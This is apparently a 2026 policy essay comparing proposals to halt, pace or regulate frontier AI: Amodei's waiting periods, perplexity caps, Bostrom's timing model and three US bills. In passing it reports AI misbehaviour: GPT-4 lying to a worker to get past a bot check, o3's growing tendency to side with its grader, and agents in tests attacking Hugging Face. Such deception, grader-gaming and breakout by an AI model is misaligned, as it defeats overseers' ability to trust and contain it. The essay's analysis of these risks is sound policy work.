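METR's reviews give supporters of a halt a good argument. The reviews called the risk low mainly because models couldn't yet cause a catastrophe, and somebody should have another reason for calling it low before that stops being true. A premature launch could also do permanent harm, which is worse than losing some years of benefits to a needless delay.

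For every serious path to failure on the map, the builders would need a barrier and good evidence that it would work the first time. The map would never be complete, so in practice the decision would depend on whether experts thought the remaining gaps were small enough.

Critics can object that such a consensus may never come, especially if researchers would need to study models that nobody is allowed to build. Supporters can reply that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, which Amodei, who opposes a halt, calls a gold mine. The political objection is harder to answer, because Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to ban superintelligence, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

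### Continue at a limited pace

Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants to pace development, limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up.

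The September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. The November essay turned part of this into principles for legislation. A developer would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and embedded evaluators would check that the safeguards worked as described.

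Under these principles, the developer has to produce the evidence, but work continues unless officials find an unacceptable risk. At certain levels of ability, the burden of proof moves to the developer, which could go no further without matching improvements in safety and security. A failure map would show which barriers have to exist before each level is reached. For instance, before training a model that could take over outside computers, a company might have to show that its test environment was sealed and that a named person could halt a run.

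Amodei's speed limit concerns AI that helps to build its successors. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Lifland likes the idea but estimates that it would buy little time:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
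|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a longer delay. They are also based on the generous assumptions that the 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the same model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

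A waiting period also has to be long enough for someone to finish checking the model. A 90-day wait starting on 15 July, the date Anthropic's August report covers, would have ended a week before METR's review came out.

The deeper disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. America's lead over China is much shorter than what Lifland wants, so a domestic slowdown could provide enough time for Amodei's plan but not for his. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

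Anthropic's lobbying has also raised doubts about its commitment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's November principles are stricter and would leave states free to go further in most areas.

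### What should a speed limit measure?

Pacing AI development requires a measure of how capable a model is. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

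Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. With *n* such probabilities:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. On average, its uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Developers can track perplexity during training, before the model is put to use, which is an advantage over testing the finished product.

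Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That shift is worrying because, in the o3 experiments, the tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its agents more capable using a method that seems to encourage this flaw.

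Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials could enforce such a cap without judging how safe a model is, but they would have to tell research apart from other uses of the same chips.

### Would a pause in 2023 have taught anything?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyber attacks, so safety researchers had little to study.

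The letter's signatories wanted to use the time for other work. Companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check, and governments would set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. None of this requires a model that can deceive anyone. Several causes of the 2026 incidents were equally simple, and a company could have practised sealing a network and halting a run with 2023 models.

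The models were also slightly more informative than bacteria. In a test before its release, GPT-4 told a worker it was trying to recruit that it had a vision impairment, to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Researchers had set up the situation and helped the model, but it was an early example of deception. Amodei's own *Concrete Problems*, written in 2016 when the systems available to study were far weaker, gave one of the better warnings about reward hacking.

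Still, Amodei is probably right about experiments. Nobody in 2023 could have watched 1,200 agents organise themselves on a message board. A six-month pause would have delayed the models researchers could learn from by about as long as the dangerous ones, so its value would have depended almost entirely on the institutions people built in the meantime. Six months is a short time to create a regulator, and the letter's supporters can't show that governments would have used the time well.

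Amodei's argument is therefore about when to slow down, but people only learn that models have become worth studying after building them. Someone who used the same test in early 2026 might have waited for better models before slowing down, and the attack on Hugging Face came that July.

### Continue, and learn from use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the factories around it. They distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it. A hospital or bank will normally let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, so a machine that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before it controlled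 anything important.

On this view, people who want to restrict AI have to justify doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify drastic limits, and that such limits could do harm. If only a few companies are allowed to have powerful AI, many people will depend on the same systems, and defenders will have fewer tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, including unexpected ones.

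They would put many defences outside the model because of how they understand misuse. An AI writing a persuasive email can't distinguish a sender who is selling shoes from one who is stealing passwords, because the difference is in what the sender does next. Email filters, browsers and banks can detect more of the attack and are better placed to stop it.

Developers also learn things from real use that they can't learn in a test. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and watched for misuse between stages. By the last stage it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The early releases let analysts observe how people used the model rather than only argue about how they would. More recently, Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only in use.

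Development can move to the next step once AI has been used without serious trouble and there are signs that people could repair the damage if trouble came. A failure map would show where to put defences outside the AI company, such as offline backups in hospitals. It would also have to identify irreversible failures, because learning from use doesn't work for those.

The events of 2026 expose a gap in this argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never had to earn trust in minor tasks before OpenAI gave them tools and computing power for a test. An AI company can use a model to help develop its successor the day training ends, even if new technology spreads slowly through hospitals and banks. Amodei's waiting period would add some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect elsewhere.

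Resilience is useful even if claims about the speed of AI development are wrong. Hospital backups would help during a pause, under a speed limit or with neither, and people can pay for them without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Is a year's delay worth it?

Suppose a developer believes that its next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. A year of research would cut this to 3%, but during that year a less careful rival would get ahead and add 1.5 percentage points. These figures are invented. Ignoring the tiny overlap between the two risks:

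gain from waiting = 5 − 3 − 1.5 = 0.5 points

With about 8.3 billion people alive, half a point is equivalent to about 42 million expected deaths avoided. Small changes in the inputs can remove the gain or reverse it:

| Developer's risk after a year | Rival adds | Total risk after waiting | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 points | 4.5% | 42 million |
| 3% | nothing | 3% | 166 million |
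| 3% | 2 points | 5% | none |
| 4% | 1.5 points | 5.5% | 42 million more deaths |

Waiting also postpones benefits. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 62 million people die every year, and that a successful superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. If superintelligence would prevent all of them, a year's delay would lose 62 million lives and save 42 million, so the developer should go ahead. If it would prevent fewer than about two thirds, the developer should wait. Without the rival, the developer should wait in either case.

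Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In the simplest version of the model, people alive now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if AI reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives longer lives on average than never launching when:

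(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

A developer that can wait for safer methods has a better option than going ahead now or never. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, and is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting achieves little if safety barely improves. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer delay, because the centuries of extra life that AI might bring count for less.

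In the model, the yearly chance of death without superintelligence is constant. To give people 40 more years on average, that chance has to be one in 40, or 2.5%, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the population each year. This difference can change whether it is better to launch or wait. For the developer with no rival, whose risk falls from 5% to 3%, launching now gives an average of 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years of life. Waiting a year gives about 1,325 years with the higher death rate and about 1,349 with the lower one. The lower rate is more realistic for a one-year delay.

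Bostrom also counts only people alive today. If everyone who could live in the future counted too, even half a percentage point of extinction risk would outweigh a year of lost benefits. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says a planned analysis from an impersonal point of view, which would focus on minimising existential risk, might never be finished. Existing people also care about more than how long they live. In a reply to comments on the paper, Bostrom accepts that wanting one's children to have happy lives favours a later launch, while wanting the same for one's parents favours an earlier one.

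The right delay therefore differs from person to person. Someone who is gravely ill has much more to gain from speed than a healthy child does. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, reaches the related conclusion that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger ones. These differences are a reason not to leave the decision to a few executives, and they support the *Statement on Superintelligence*'s demand for public consent.

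For many settings of his model, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Amodei also thinks a pause is most useful once there are capable AI models to study. But this approach assumes that a finished AI model is safe to keep while people study it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests at the time.

Nobody could estimate the 5%, the 3% or the 1.5 points accurately enough to trust a difference of half a point. A failure map lets people ask more manageable questions, such as which paths a year's research would block and whether the rival could use the results. A cheap way to seal a test network, for example, would also protect the rival's models if the developer published it. An agreement that held both companies back could remove the 1.5 points, which would reduce the risk more than most improvements to the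 research. It would also make a longer delay possible. Without one, if a second year of research cut the developer's own risk only from 3% to 2% while the rival added another 1.5 points, the total would be back at 5%.

### What three bills in Congress would demand

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier AI in the United States. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

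| Proposal | Evidence before a model proceeds | Who checks it | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, without its original Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval before release | Independent organisations | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
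| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal or external deployment, and compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

The FRONTIER bill has changed since the summer. The 23 July version, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set national rules so that companies didn't face a different law in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depended on the developer's size. Unless the regulator stepped in, a developer could satisfy rules like these by describing its risks thoroughly, even if the risks were high.

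MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would need permission to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach permanent. But the requirement applies at release, so it wouldn't have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

SAFE would begin earlier. One of its sponsors, Representative Celeste Maloy, says companies should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft goes further and would also have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also limit how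 fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE is the only one of the three that could impose the kind of pacing Amodei wants.

None of the bills would make developers wait for a scientific consensus, as the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* want. They also leave the hardest question to the regulator. Under SAFE, for example, officials would have to write the safety standards. A standard based only on dangers that companies can already test for would miss the same failures as the companies' own frameworks. The law could instead require each developer to submit its failure map, including the paths it has no good test for, and to explain why development should go ahead despite those gaps.

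None of the three is law. Progress was slow even before the November elections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to order an emergency halt, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January, those measures would begin in July 2028, about ten months after the latest date in Amodei's botnet warning.
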